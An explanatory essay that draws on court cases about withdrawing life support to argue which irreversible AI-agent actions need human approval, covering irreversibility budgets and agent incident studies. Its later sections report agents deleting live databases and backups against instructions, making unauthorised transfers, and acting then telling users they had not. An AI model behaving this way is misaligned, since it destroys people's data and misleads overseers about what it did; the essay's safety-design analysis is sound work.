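# Which irreversible decisions AI should never make alone: lessons from the law on withdrawing life support

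## How withdrawing life support came under law, and why it bears on AI

Life-sustaining treatment is treatment, such as a ventilator or tube feeding, without which doctors expect the patient to die. Withdrawal means stopping that treatment after it has begun. Many of these patients lack capacity, the ability to understand, make and express a decision about their own care, so someone else, called a surrogate, has to decide for them. Since the 1970s, courts, legislatures and hospitals have developed rules about who may decide, on what evidence and after what checks.

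People who build AI systems now face a related problem. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or machines as well as producing text. Some of its possible actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects soon enough and at a low enough cost to matter to those affected. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which of these actions need a human's approval and how to make that approval more than a formality. Medicine has worked on both questions for fifty years, and researchers have recorded much about where its answers fall short.

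### How some deaths became decisions

Before doctors could ventilate patients for long periods, a patient who stopped breathing died, and nobody had to decide whether to continue life support. This changed in Copenhagen in 1952, when a polio epidemic filled the Blegdam Hospital with people too weak to breathe. The hospital had one iron lung and six smaller respirators. The anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen proposed opening the windpipe and pushing air into the lungs by hand with a bag. According to *Bjørn Ibsen* (Ángeles-Sistac, Morán-Chorro and Morales-Quinteros, 2024), about 1,500 students squeezed the bags for a total of 165,000 hours, and mortality fell from 87 percent to about 40 percent almost overnight. *Milestones in the history of neurocritical care* (Kollmar and De Georgia, 2023) gives a fall from 80 to 25 percent.

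In October 1953, more than a year after Ibsen's first success, 20 of his team's 318 patients still needed continuous ventilation. A ventilator can keep a patient alive through a crisis, but it can also keep alive a patient who has no prospect of getting better, and it will continue until somebody stops it. Ibsen said in a 1974 radio interview that he had taken patients off the ventilator when he judged their illness insurmountable. Critics accused him of murder, but prosecutors never charged him. The next year, he remarked that the early difficulty had been keeping the patient alive, but "today, it has become a problem to let him die".

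Feeding changed in the same way. The neurologist Julius Korein, in testimony quoted in the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *In re Quinlan* (1976), recalled that doctors had once been unable to get enough calories into such patients, but that high-calorie tube feeds could now sustain them for years. From 1980, doctors could also place a feeding tube through the wall of the abdomen without open surgery. These tubes last a year or longer, according to *Acceptability and outcomes of the Percutaneous Endoscopic Gastrostomy (PEG) tube placement*.

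*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in patients with severe acquired brain injuries* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026) describes how the question at the bedside moved from "Can we keep this patient alive?" to "Should we?" Doctors now face that second question routinely. *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)* (2021) covered 87,951 admissions to 199 units in 36 countries. Doctors limited life-sustaining treatment in 10,401 of them, or 11.8 percent. They withheld it (did not start it) in 5,661 cases and withdrew it in 4,680. Practice varied widely by region. Among patients who died or whose treatment was limited, doctors withdrew treatment from 53 percent in Northern Europe and 6 percent in Latin America. One in five patients whose treatment was limited left hospital alive, so death is expected after such a decision but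 not certain.

### The case of Karen Ann Quinlan

In April 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing for at least two periods of fifteen minutes, for reasons the court later called unclear. The lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. At Saint Clare's Hospital in Denville, New Jersey, doctors diagnosed a persistent vegetative state. She slept and woke, blinked and cried out, but showed no awareness of anyone or anything. She was not brain-dead, because her brain stem still partly worked, and everyone in the case came to accept that she was legally alive. A respirator helped her breathe and a tube through the nose fed her. The experts believed that she could not survive without the respirator, and none would predict that she could live more than a year even with it.

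Her parents asked the neurologist in charge, Robert Morse, to take her off the machine. He refused because he understood medical standards to forbid it for a patient who was not brain-dead. A neurologist who testified for the State agreed that no doctor would do it. But Korein told the same court about "judicious neglect" and an unwritten practice of not resuscitating patients who were dying in agony from cancer. So doctors were already letting some patients die, under conventions that outsiders could not inspect.

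Her father, Joseph Quinlan, asked a court to make him her guardian, with express power to stop the respirator. Her doctors opposed him, as did the hospital, the county prosecutor, the state's attorney general and the lawyer the trial judge had appointed to represent her. The judge denied his request.

All seven justices of the Supreme Court of New Jersey sided with Quinlan's father. They reasoned that if Quinlan were lucid for an hour and understood her condition, her constitutional right of privacy would let her refuse the respirator, even though she would die. The State has an interest in preserving life, but that interest weakens "as the degree of bodily invasion increases and the prognosis dims". The justices then reasoned, in the step that mattered for later patients, that losing the ability to use a right should not destroy it. The only practical way to preserve Quinlan's right was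 to let her guardian and family give their best judgment of whether she would have used it.

The justices rejected the argument that Joseph Quinlan had a parental right of his own to end the treatment; he could only exercise his daughter's right. They also gave little weight to what friends remembered her saying about such cases, which they found too remote and impersonal. This left little evidence to support the guardian's judgment, so the justices relied on their belief that the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same way. One could object that what most people would choose does not establish what she would have chosen.

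The permission applied only if her doctors concluded that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state" and a hospital ethics committee agreed. In that case, nobody who took part would face civil or criminal liability.

According to Religion News Service, doctors then took her off the respirator for longer and longer periods, and she learned to manage without it. The Hastings Center's *50 Years After Quinlan* records that she was off it by 22 May 1976. She lived for nine more years on tube feeding, which her parents never asked anyone to stop, and died in June 1985 without regaining awareness. The experts had correctly predicted that she would not wake, but they were badly wrong about what would happen when the respirator was removed.

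### Letting die and killing

A guardian cannot authorise withdrawing treatment if doing so is killing. The New Jersey justices gave the prosecutor two answers. Quinlan's death would come from "existing natural causes", so it would not be homicide, and even if it were considered homicide, it would not be unlawful, because the doctors would be giving effect to a right. Even so, two California doctors faced murder charges in 1983, according to The Hastings Center, for withdrawing life support from a comatose patient at the family's request. They were not tried for murder because a court held that a doctor has no legal duty to continue treatment that has proven ineffective.

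The fullest American defence of the distinction is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). Three New York doctors had argued that the state treated dying patients unequally, because those on life support could hasten death by having it removed while others could not ask for lethal drugs. A federal appeals court agreed, calling the ending of life support "nothing more nor less than assisted suicide". The Supreme Court reversed, citing causation and intent. A patient who refuses a ventilator dies of the underlying disease, while one who takes a lethal prescription dies of the drug. A doctor who withdraws treatment may intend only to respect the patient's wishes, but one who assists a suicide must intend the death. The justices accepted that a doctor withdrawing treatment could also intend the death in some cases and that the line is not always clear. They held only that a state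 could reasonably draw it.

The causal argument is harder to make when the patient is not dying. Anthony Bland was 17 when the crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in 1989 destroyed the higher part of his brain. He breathed unaided, and with tube feeding he might have lived for many years. In the House of Lords' *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), counsel opposing withdrawal argued that withdrawing feeding, not Bland's condition or the disaster, would cause his death. The judges still allowed it, because a doctor has no duty to continue treatment that brings the patient no benefit, and it is no crime to omit what one has no duty to do. Lord Keith treated the feeding tube as part of the medical treatment. Many people reject that premise; *Nonconsensual withdrawal of nutrition and hydration in prolonged disorders of consciousness* cites several authors who regard tube feeding as standard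 care that doctors owe to any patient.

Lord Goff, another of the judges, considered an intruder who switches off the machine. The intruder does physically what the doctor does, yet Lord Goff had no doubt that the intruder kills. So the legal difference depends much more on who acts, and with what authority, than on the physical act. Lord Mustill voted with his colleagues but feared that they were adding to the distortions of a legal structure already "morally and intellectually misshapen". His unease seems justified, because the distinction works tolerably as a rule for doctors who have permission but doesn't explain well why the permission is right.

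Courts accepted the distinction between killing and letting die and classed withdrawing life support as letting die, but they still required authority, evidence and review before anyone went ahead. This matters for AI agents because an agent can do permanent harm by letting a service lapse or shutting off a supply, just as it can by deleting something. A designer who exempts "merely stopping" from approval would be giving agents a freedom that the law never gave doctors.

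### The safeguards, in the order a case meets them

Courts and hospitals gradually placed a series of checks on the permission to withdraw life support. The details vary by country, and many cases never reach the later checks.

1. Doctors establish a prognosis, meaning what is wrong with the patient and how likely recovery is.
2. The law identifies a surrogate, who is someone the patient appointed or, failing that, usually a close relative.
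3. The surrogate applies a standard: substituted judgment, which asks what this patient would have chosen, or best interests, which asks what would be best for the patient.
4. A qualified person who took no part in the first assessment, and who is free to disagree with it, gives a second opinion.
5. An ethics committee, a hospital body that reviews hard treatment decisions, advises on the case and sometimes has to approve it.
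6. A court rules where the people involved cannot agree, or where the law requires a judge's approval in any event.

British doctors already had a version of the early steps when the House of Lords heard Bland's case. Under 1992 guidance from the British Medical Association, they were to attempt rehabilitation for at least six months and wait until twelve months after the injury before confirming that a vegetative state was irreversible. Two independent doctors then had to agree with the diagnosis, and the family's wishes carried great weight. These checks catch different mistakes, since a second neurologist may notice a wrong diagnosis without knowing that the patient's son stands to inherit.

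### Where the human stands when an AI agent acts

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its data storage, and the agent concludes that the company no longer needs a set of old backups. The company could have set things up in three ways.

In the first, the AI advises. It recommends deleting the backups, and they are kept unless an engineer agrees. In the second, the AI acts unless a human stops it. It posts a notice that it will delete the backups at midnight, and does so if nobody objects. In the third, the AI acts with no human involved, and the engineers find out from a log or when they need the backups and find them missing.

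A sign-off is a named human's approval, and the action does not go ahead without it. Only the first arrangement requires one. Under the second, silence has the same effect as consent, so the deletion goes ahead whether the engineer studied the notice and was satisfied or was away on holiday. By contrast, Quinlan's respirator could be withdrawn only if her guardian, her doctors and the committee all agreed, so any of them could keep it running by doing nothing.

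An AI decides alone when its choice takes effect without a human who could have understood and refused it. This depends on what the human is able to do, not on whether the company requires approval or lets the AI proceed unless someone objects. An agent is still deciding alone when an engineer approves forty of its deletions an hour and cannot tell which ones matter. If a person who knows what the backups contain gets a clear warning and a day to respond, the agent is not deciding alone, even though the deletion will proceed unless that person objects.

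Medicine offers designers procedures that people have already tried, with some mixed evidence of how well they work. Abboud and colleagues reviewed 81 studies of withdrawal after severe brain injury and found that each additional year of age typically raised the likelihood of withdrawal by 2 to 6 percent. In one large study of bleeding around the brain, the odds of withdrawal were 30 percent lower for Black patients and 60 percent lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients. Differences in what families want could explain part of this, so the figures do not establish prejudice, but they make it hard to believe that prognosis alone drives the decisions. In *Marking the 40th Anniversary of In re Quinlan’s Landmark Contribution*, the law professor Norman Cantor admits that he had expected the ruling to resolve most such cases, which it did not. Many people leave no instructions, some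 leave vague ones, and surrogates do not always follow clear ones.

None of this proves anything about AI by itself. The law of withdrawal grew out of a patient's right to refuse treatment of her own body. No such right underlies a decision to delete a company's records or cut power to a district, which may harm thousands of strangers. Withdrawal is also slow and concerns one patient at a time, while copies of the same agent can make the same mistake in many places within seconds. Each procedure borrowed from this law therefore needs a reason that still applies when there is no patient. Doctors wait months before they call a vegetative state permanent because some patients improve in that time and the diagnosis becomes more certain. Similarly, a delay before an agent acts is useful only if someone will use the time to gather more information.

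## Working out which AI actions cannot be undone

Doctors establish a prognosis before anyone discusses withdrawing life support, because the rest of the procedure depends on whether the patient could recover. Similarly, the designer of an AI agent needs to work out which of its actions people could put right afterwards. Marking too many actions as permanent will have people constantly approving harmless steps, but the designer will discover any permanent actions left unmarked only after they cause damage.

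### Four questions about undoing an action

Whether an action is irreversible depends on who would have to undo it, how much time they have, what it would cost them, and whose situation they are trying to restore.

Suppose an agent deletes a pharmacy's prescription records. The agent cannot restore them, but an engineer with last night's copy can do so in six hours. That delay would be fine for an archive but is too long for a patient who needs insulin this afternoon. Restoring the records from a good copy costs a day's wages, but having a specialist reconstruct them from a damaged disk may cost more than the pharmacy can pay. Even a perfect restoration helps only the pharmacy if the patient who went without insulin is already in hospital.

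*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions can be undone exactly, as when an agent sets a flag that it can later unset. Compensable actions cannot, but a further action can make the result acceptable. For example, the agent can send a correction after a mistaken email or pay a fee to cancel a ticket. Actions are irreversible if compensation is impossible or costs too much, as when a payment has settled or unique data has been deleted without a backup. By these definitions, if an agent has done something irreversible that conflicts with what its user now wants, no later plan can fully satisfy the user, however capable the model is.

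This grading accounts well for how burdensome a remedy is, but barely accounts for whom the remedy helps. "Acceptable" here means acceptable to the person instructing the agent. If an email reveals a colleague's illness, a correction may satisfy the sender without helping the colleague.

### Six actions compared

The table applies the four questions to six actions, with database deletion split according to whether a backup exists.

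| Action | Who could undo it | Within what time | At what cost | Who may be left with the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Nobody, once someone has read it; the sender can only correct it | Seconds, if the mail system holds messages back | Usually small | Readers, and anyone the email discusses |
| Deleting a database that has a separate, working backup | The company's engineers | Hours | Staff time and lost business | Customers who needed the data meanwhile |
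| Deleting a database that has no backup | Perhaps a recovery specialist | Until new data overwrites the old | High, with no certain result | Everyone who relied on the data |
| Making a bank transfer | The bank before settlement; afterwards usually the recipient | Until the payment settles | Small at first, then possibly the whole sum | The payer |
| Publishing a model's weights | Nobody, once others have copies | Until the first download | No payment would recover every copy | Anyone whom a user of the model harms |
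| Striking a target with a weapon | Nobody | Until impact, if the operator can abort | Nothing would be enough | The dead, the injured and their families |
| Switching off a ventilator | Staff at the bedside | Minutes, if the patient cannot breathe alone | Possible brain damage even if they restart it | The patient and the family |

Sending an email or releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) cannot be undone, because other people then hold copies. A developer can take weights offline an hour after posting them but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. This matters little if the model predicts bus arrivals, but it is grave if the model could help someone make a pathogen.

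The severity of an action needs to be assessed separately from whether it can be undone. An agent that locks every nurse in a hospital out of the medication system has caused a grave problem, even though an administrator may be able to restore access in five minutes. A reminder sent with a spelling mistake can't be unsent, but the mistake is harmless. If a company required approval for every permanent action, its staff would spend most of their attention reviewing trivial ones.

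Whether switching off a ventilator can be undone depends on the patient. A patient who cannot breathe alone may suffer brain damage within minutes, whereas Karen Ann Quinlan lived for years without her respirator. Nobody can predict the effect without examining the patient. Similarly, deleting a database can be a nuisance or a catastrophe, depending on what copies exist.

### The irreversibility budget

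Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each tool call, meaning a single use of some software or equipment, gets a score from 0 to 1. Reading from a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The scores take account of whether anyone can reverse the change, how many people or things it affects, and how urgently someone would need to reverse it. A running total then adds up the scores of the calls that the agent has executed:

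I(t) = s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₜ)

Here s(a₁) is the score of the first call, s(a₂) is the score of the second, and so on up to call t. A commander sets a limit, and when the total reaches or passes it, the agent must pause until a human authorises it to continue. This is meant to catch a series of calls that are each minor and authorised but together commit the operators to something they cannot undo.

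Suppose every action scores 0.1 and the limit is 1. After nine actions the total is 0.9 and the agent carries on. The tenth brings the total to 1.0, so the agent stops, and the commander decides whether to grant a new allowance. (A programmer should count in whole tenths. Adding 0.1 ten times in ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives 0.9999999999999999, which is less than 1, and the agent would get an eleventh action.)

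The total includes only calls that the agent has already executed, so the agent pauses only after the action that exhausts the budget. This hardly matters with ten equal small actions. But if the total stands at 0.9 and the next action is a weapons release that scores 1, the agent releases the weapon and asks for permission only afterward, when the total has reached 1.9.

A safer rule would first add the proposed action's score to the total and require approval if the result would reach the limit of 1. If approval were required only when the total would exceed 1, an agent that had used none of its budget could release a weapon without asking anyone.

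Sahoo also requires agents to display the calls they plan to make and how much of the budget these would use, so that an operator can step in early. This helps, but the AI still acts unless a human stops it, so the safeguard fails if the operator isn't watching.

The size of the limit matters too. In Sahoo's hypothetical scenario, eight surveillance drones each have a limit of 5 and share a collective limit of 25. If a commander gave armed drones the same allowance, one drone could make five weapons releases before the budget rule stopped it. Another rule in the same framework would apply sooner, because it restricts an agent to reversible actions once less than 60 percent of its budget remains. The armed drone would reach that point after its third release. In the simpler example with a limit of 1, the agent would reach it after the fifth action, not the tenth. Neither rule is a substitute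 for requiring approval of every action that scores 1, whatever the total.

#### Who sets the scores

Under Sahoo's framework, developers build the scoring into the agent, procurement agencies verify it, regulators set minimum standards for the method, and commanders set the limit and replenish it. Developers have a reason to score low, since an agent that pauses less often looks more capable. Halving every score doubles the number of actions before a pause, and a buyer might not notice without comparing the scores with what later proved recoverable. Choosing between a score of 0.1 and 0.2 for a given action is a guess until the framework's measures are calibrated by experiment, which Sahoo acknowledges still needs to be done.

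The scale also loses information about severity. Because it stops at 1, a strike on an empty hut and a strike on a crowded market can both score 1. Ten emails that score 0.1 each would together use as much of the budget as either strike.

#### Small steps and changing circumstances

Many small steps do add up under this system, as long as each scores more than zero. But an agent might switch off a company's nightly backups, which scores 0 because anyone can switch them on again. Over the next month the old copies expire. The agent then deletes a table of customer records. The records are gone for good, but the total is only 0.1, because the developers assumed when they set the score for deletion that the company would have backups.

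The score is assigned to a type of action, but the damage depends on the state of the thing it affects. In a real case described in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), three developers on one team had turned off approvals for individual commands because the interruptions slowed their work. During debugging, two of their agents issued commands to delete tables from live databases. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing. But the controls had not distinguished scratch tables from critical ones before the commands ran. A fixed score for deleting a table would have been too high in this case and might be far too low for a critical table.

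Doctors deal with this by examining the patient. The equivalent check for an agent, made immediately before it deletes the table, would establish what the table contains and whether a working copy exists somewhere the agent cannot reach.

### How often agents act irreversibly

The largest count so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About 8,000 of these calls, or 0.8 percent, appeared to be irreversible. Of all the calls sampled, about 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way.

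Claude classified the calls behind these figures. Anthropic's researchers checked its work and found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the share with a human involved is an upper bound. The researchers also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where one job can involve many file edits, and this lowers the irreversible share.

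Even if few calls are irreversible, many jobs may include one. If irreversible calls were spread evenly at 0.8 percent, a job of 100 calls would have about a 55 percent chance of containing at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the chance is likely to be lower for most jobs and much higher for some. The researchers judged each call in isolation, so their count would leave out a series of harmless-looking steps like the one that ended with the lost customer records.

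The definition of "irreversible" also affects the count. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues class as compensable. Under their classification, the irreversible share of the same actions could be well below 0.8 percent.

### What agents have destroyed

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car rental firms. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, a single call to the hosting provider took nine seconds to remove the database and all the backups stored at the same level. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. The company eventually recovered the data, according to MITSMR Middle East's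 *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS could therefore reverse the deletion, but any rental firm that could not operate in the meantime lost that business permanently.

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He got them back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). PocketOS had backups too, but one call could delete them along with the original. In a third case, from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Backups existed in all three cases, so checking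 only for their existence would not tell a designer whether the data could be recovered.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Where the reports showed whether the victim could recover, 40 percent of the harm was unrecoverable, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent was easy to fix. People are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, so these figures are a poor guide to the average mistake.

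The same reports show why the text of a command is a poor guide to its effect. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but on many systems that character also stands for the user's home directory. Because the agent had not marked it as an ordinary character, the command deleted the whole directory. Leaking a secret is also permanent, because changing a leaked password does not undo a stranger's having read it. In 68 percent of the cases where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. A person who relies on the agent to report a mistake may therefore not hear of it until the old copies needed to undo it have expired.

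### Whether models notice in time

An agent that could recognise an irreversible action beforehand would make the designer's task much easier. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability with 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, means it should refuse or ask for clarification. A model scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right, so a model that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25 percent.

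The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act, but held back in only 59.1 percent of those where they should not. They were no more careful when a task would change the state of the simulated world, holding back correctly in 58.5 percent of those tasks and 61.8 percent of those that asked only for information. Developers have released stronger models since, but Liu and colleagues found that newer generations of a model often got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back.

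Seven models cancelled a flight and only afterwards pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that a required check was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In 115 runs an agent took the action and then told the user it had not, so a user who read only that message would believe there was nothing to undo.

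Real incidents often involve a hazard that nobody mentions in the instructions. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records that the user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this incident offline in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They gave agents a bug to fix in a project whose tests used the live database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its work would wipe 1,206 records. Current models wiped the records in about half the runs. In a control version that differed only in using a temporary database for the tests, the records survived all 15 runs.

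Across 108 such reconstructions, agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs, against at most 1 percent in the controls. A sixth, newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did so in 12 percent of runs on the 63 reconstructions it completed. Wang and colleagues also examined 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm. Data loss was the most common result, occurring in 32 of them. In 62 of the incidents, there was no attacker and the agents were doing what they had been asked to do.

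Harm fell for all five models when the researchers followed each tool output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence (for example, that the tests would erase the live database). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell to 2 percent. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83 and 98 percent. So the models could often avoid permanent damage when told the relevant fact. But Wang and colleagues could write the warning because they had built the hazard themselves. A company would have to find out, before the agent starts work, which databases its tests can reach and where the other copies are.

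## Setting the default and the burden of proof

After identifying the actions that nobody can undo, a designer has two choices to make for each. The first is the default, which is what happens if nobody decides or the evidence falls short. The second is how sure somebody must be before departing from the default. A stricter standard of proof leaves more cases to the default, so the designer should consider the two together. The U.S. Supreme Court divided over both in 1990, in a Missouri case about a feeding tube.

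### Nancy Cruzan

On 11 January 1983 Nancy Cruzan, aged 25, lost control of her car. Rescuers found her face down in a ditch with no detectable breathing or heartbeat. Paramedics restarted both, but her brain had gone without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes, and permanent damage generally occurs after six. Surgeons later put a feeding tube into her stomach with the consent of her husband at the time. She breathed without a machine but never regained awareness. Missouri paid for her care, at about $130,000 a year according to the Los Angeles Times' *Comatose Woman Dies 12 Days After Life Support Is Halted* (1990).

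Cruzan's parents asked the state hospital to stop feeding her, but the staff refused to do so without a court's approval. A trial judge approved the request, relying on a conversation in which Cruzan had told a housemate that, if sick or injured, she would not want to go on living unless she could live "at least halfway normally". The judge had also appointed a lawyer, called a guardian ad litem, to look after her interests. The guardian agreed with the ruling but appealed because he thought it his duty to take such a new question to the state's highest court.

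The Supreme Court of Missouri reversed the ruling by four votes to three. The majority found Cruzan's remarks unreliable and held that nobody could make this choice for her without either a formal living will (written instructions about future treatment) or clear and convincing evidence of her wishes. This US standard of proof is stricter than "more likely than not" and looser than "beyond reasonable doubt". Without a living will or such evidence, the default was to continue feeding her.

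### The majority's argument

In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dep't of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Missouri ruling by five votes to four, with Chief Justice Rehnquist writing for the majority.

1. Assume that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse tube feeding. (The majority did not decide whether she has.)
2. A patient who lacks capacity cannot use that right herself. A surrogate has to use it for her, and a state may take steps to ensure that the surrogate follows her wishes.
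3. A standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. The more one side has to prove, the more often it will lose when it is in fact right.
4. If a court wrongly continues treatment, somebody may still correct the mistake. Medicine may advance, new evidence of the patient's wishes may appear or the law may change. The patient may also die unexpectedly, which limits the harm.
5. If a court wrongly allows withdrawal, nobody can correct the mistake.
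6. A state may therefore make those who want withdrawal bear more of the risk of error.

Rehnquist pointed out that courts already demanded clear and convincing evidence before ending a parent's rights over a child, partly because that decision is also final. He accepted that Missouri's rule might have thwarted Cruzan's wishes, but thought no general rule could work perfectly. The ruling allowed states to adopt such a rule but did not require them to.

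The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, which later events tested. Stars and Stripes (1990) reported that three new witnesses told the county judge, Charles Teel, that Cruzan had said she would never want to live in a helpless condition. Her doctor, who had favoured continuing, changed his mind. On 14 December 1990, less than six months after the Supreme Court's ruling, Teel found the evidence clear and convincing. Staff stopped the feeding within hours, and she died twelve days later.

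So new evidence did appear, as Rehnquist had suggested it might, and the strict standard had given her family a reason to look for it. But if the new witnesses were right about her wishes, she had already spent years on the tube against them, and the correction could not undo that. Her grave marker gives 11 January 1983 as the day she departed and 26 December 1990 as the day she was at peace (Taub, 2001, *Art of Medicine*).

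### Brennan's reply

Justice William Brennan argued in his *Cruzan* dissent, which two colleagues joined, that from the patient's point of view "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable". If Cruzan would have refused the feeding tube, every year on it kept her in a state she would not have wanted, prolonged her family's suffering and distorted the memory she would leave. A later court order to stop the feeding would not undo that harm.

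Brennan also objected to Rehnquist's description of continued feeding as the "status quo". He wrote that without the State's intervention, Nancy Cruzan would have died as the natural result of the accident and her family's decision. Feeding was the status quo only because Missouri had let the hospital continue it over the family's protests. This objection seems sound, because the fact that somebody has already started a process is no evidence that letting it run is harmless.

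He also argued that until Missouri knew what Cruzan wanted, its only legitimate interest was in finding out, and that its rule made this harder. Her family had to produce clear and convincing evidence that she would refuse treatment, but nobody had to show that she would accept it. The Missouri court's majority had not considered the testimony of her mother and sister or the guardian's conclusions. It seemed to want a living will or something equally formal, which few people had. In a 1988 American Medical Association survey, 56 percent of respondents had told relatives what they would want in an irreversible coma, but only 15 percent had filled out a living will.

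Rehnquist had worried that there might be nobody in such a hearing to argue against the family. Brennan proposed a guardian ad litem with power to gather documents and question relatives, friends, clergy and doctors. Missouri's standard was meant to achieve balance "by discounting evidence", he wrote, whereas a guardian does so by looking for more.

This difference matters when designing an approval process because a stricter standard reduces wrongful withdrawals but increases wrongful continuations, while better evidence can reduce both. A judge still needs some standard, however much evidence a guardian finds. Appointing someone to look for evidence also does not guarantee a thorough search. Cruzan already had a guardian, yet the three new witnesses testified only after the Supreme Court had ruled.

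In a separate dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens accepted the strict standard of proof but objected to what the family had to prove. If only a patient's own earlier statements count, a family cannot meet the standard for a child who never made any, however clear it is that treatment does her no good. Continuing her treatment then becomes a fixed rule instead of a default, because no evidence could change the outcome.

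### The English rule

English judges ask first whether it is lawful to give the treatment. The patient's consent normally makes it lawful. If the patient cannot consent, doctors may treat only if treatment is in the patient's best interests. The Court of Appeal's *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier NHS Trust* (2026) quotes Baroness Hale's conclusion in a 2013 case that if treatment is not in the patient's best interests, it is lawful to stop it and unlawful to continue it. Doctors therefore need to justify continuing treatment as well as stopping it.

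English judges still favor preserving life. Lady Black (2018), in *An NHS Trust and others v Y*, repeated Hale's statement that judges start from "a strong presumption that it is in a person's best interests to stay alive". But this presumption concerns what is good for the particular patient, and evidence about that patient can outweigh it even if she left no instructions.

Doctors who withdraw treatment also need a justification. In the Townsend case, doctors decided against long-term dialysis for a man who had not regained consciousness after a severe stroke. They called this a clinical decision and did not take the family's objections to the Court of Protection, which handles such disputes. According to New Law Journal's *Court of Appeal rules on clinical decisions & mental capacity* (2026), Lord Justice Baker held that there is "no carve out" for clinical decisions and that the hospital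 had to decide on the patient's best interests. The UK Supreme Court (2026) has listed the hospital's appeal for 12 January 2027, so the position may change.

In theory, then, an English hospital cannot continue treatment merely because it has already begun, but some have done so for years. Mr Justice Hayden (2025), in *NHS South East London Integrated Care Board v JP*, described a man who had spent nine years in a vegetative state, most of them at the Royal Hospital for Neuro-disability in London. Tube feeding had been futile since April 2016, and there was strong evidence from early on that he would have hated his situation, but nobody applied to the court until February 2024.

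The following year, the court heard the case of another patient at the same hospital, whom it called OQD. In *NHS Kent & Medway Integrated Care Board v OQD & Anor*, Mrs Justice Lieven (2026) found that he had been there for twelve years. The hospital admitted that for the first seven it had not considered whether feeding him was in his best interests. It then took more than four years to get the case to court. Staff paused while his mother was dying, gave the family time to grieve, struggled to arrange meetings with relatives abroad and paused again when he became seriously ill. The NHS body that paid for his care reviewed it annually but relied on the hospital's own reviews.

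Most of these pauses were considerate. But OQD's neurological condition had not changed during them, so Lieven reasoned that the grounds for stopping treatment must have existed for many years. It was the fifth such case from the hospital to reach a High Court judge. Requiring a reason to continue treatment evidently achieves little unless a specific person has to give it by a set date.

### Calculating how sure to be

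The justices disagreed partly about the size of two harms, and simple arithmetic shows how much those sizes matter. Let H be the harm of acting when one should have held back, D the harm of holding back when one should have acted, and p the probability that acting is right. Both harms are relative to the correct choice, which counts as zero harm.

Expected loss from acting = (1 − p) × H

Expected loss from holding back = p × D

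Acting is better when (1 − p)H is less than pD. Adding pH to both sides gives H < p(H + D), and so:

**p > H / (H + D)**

If wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 0.5, or "more likely than not". It rises to 0.9 if wrongly acting is nine times as bad, and falls to 0.1 if the reverse is true.

Doctors have used this reasoning since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described a "therapeutic threshold" for starting treatment. *The threshold model revisited* explains that their version compares the expected value of treating and not treating a patient who may have the disease. The threshold varies greatly between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving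 chemotherapy.

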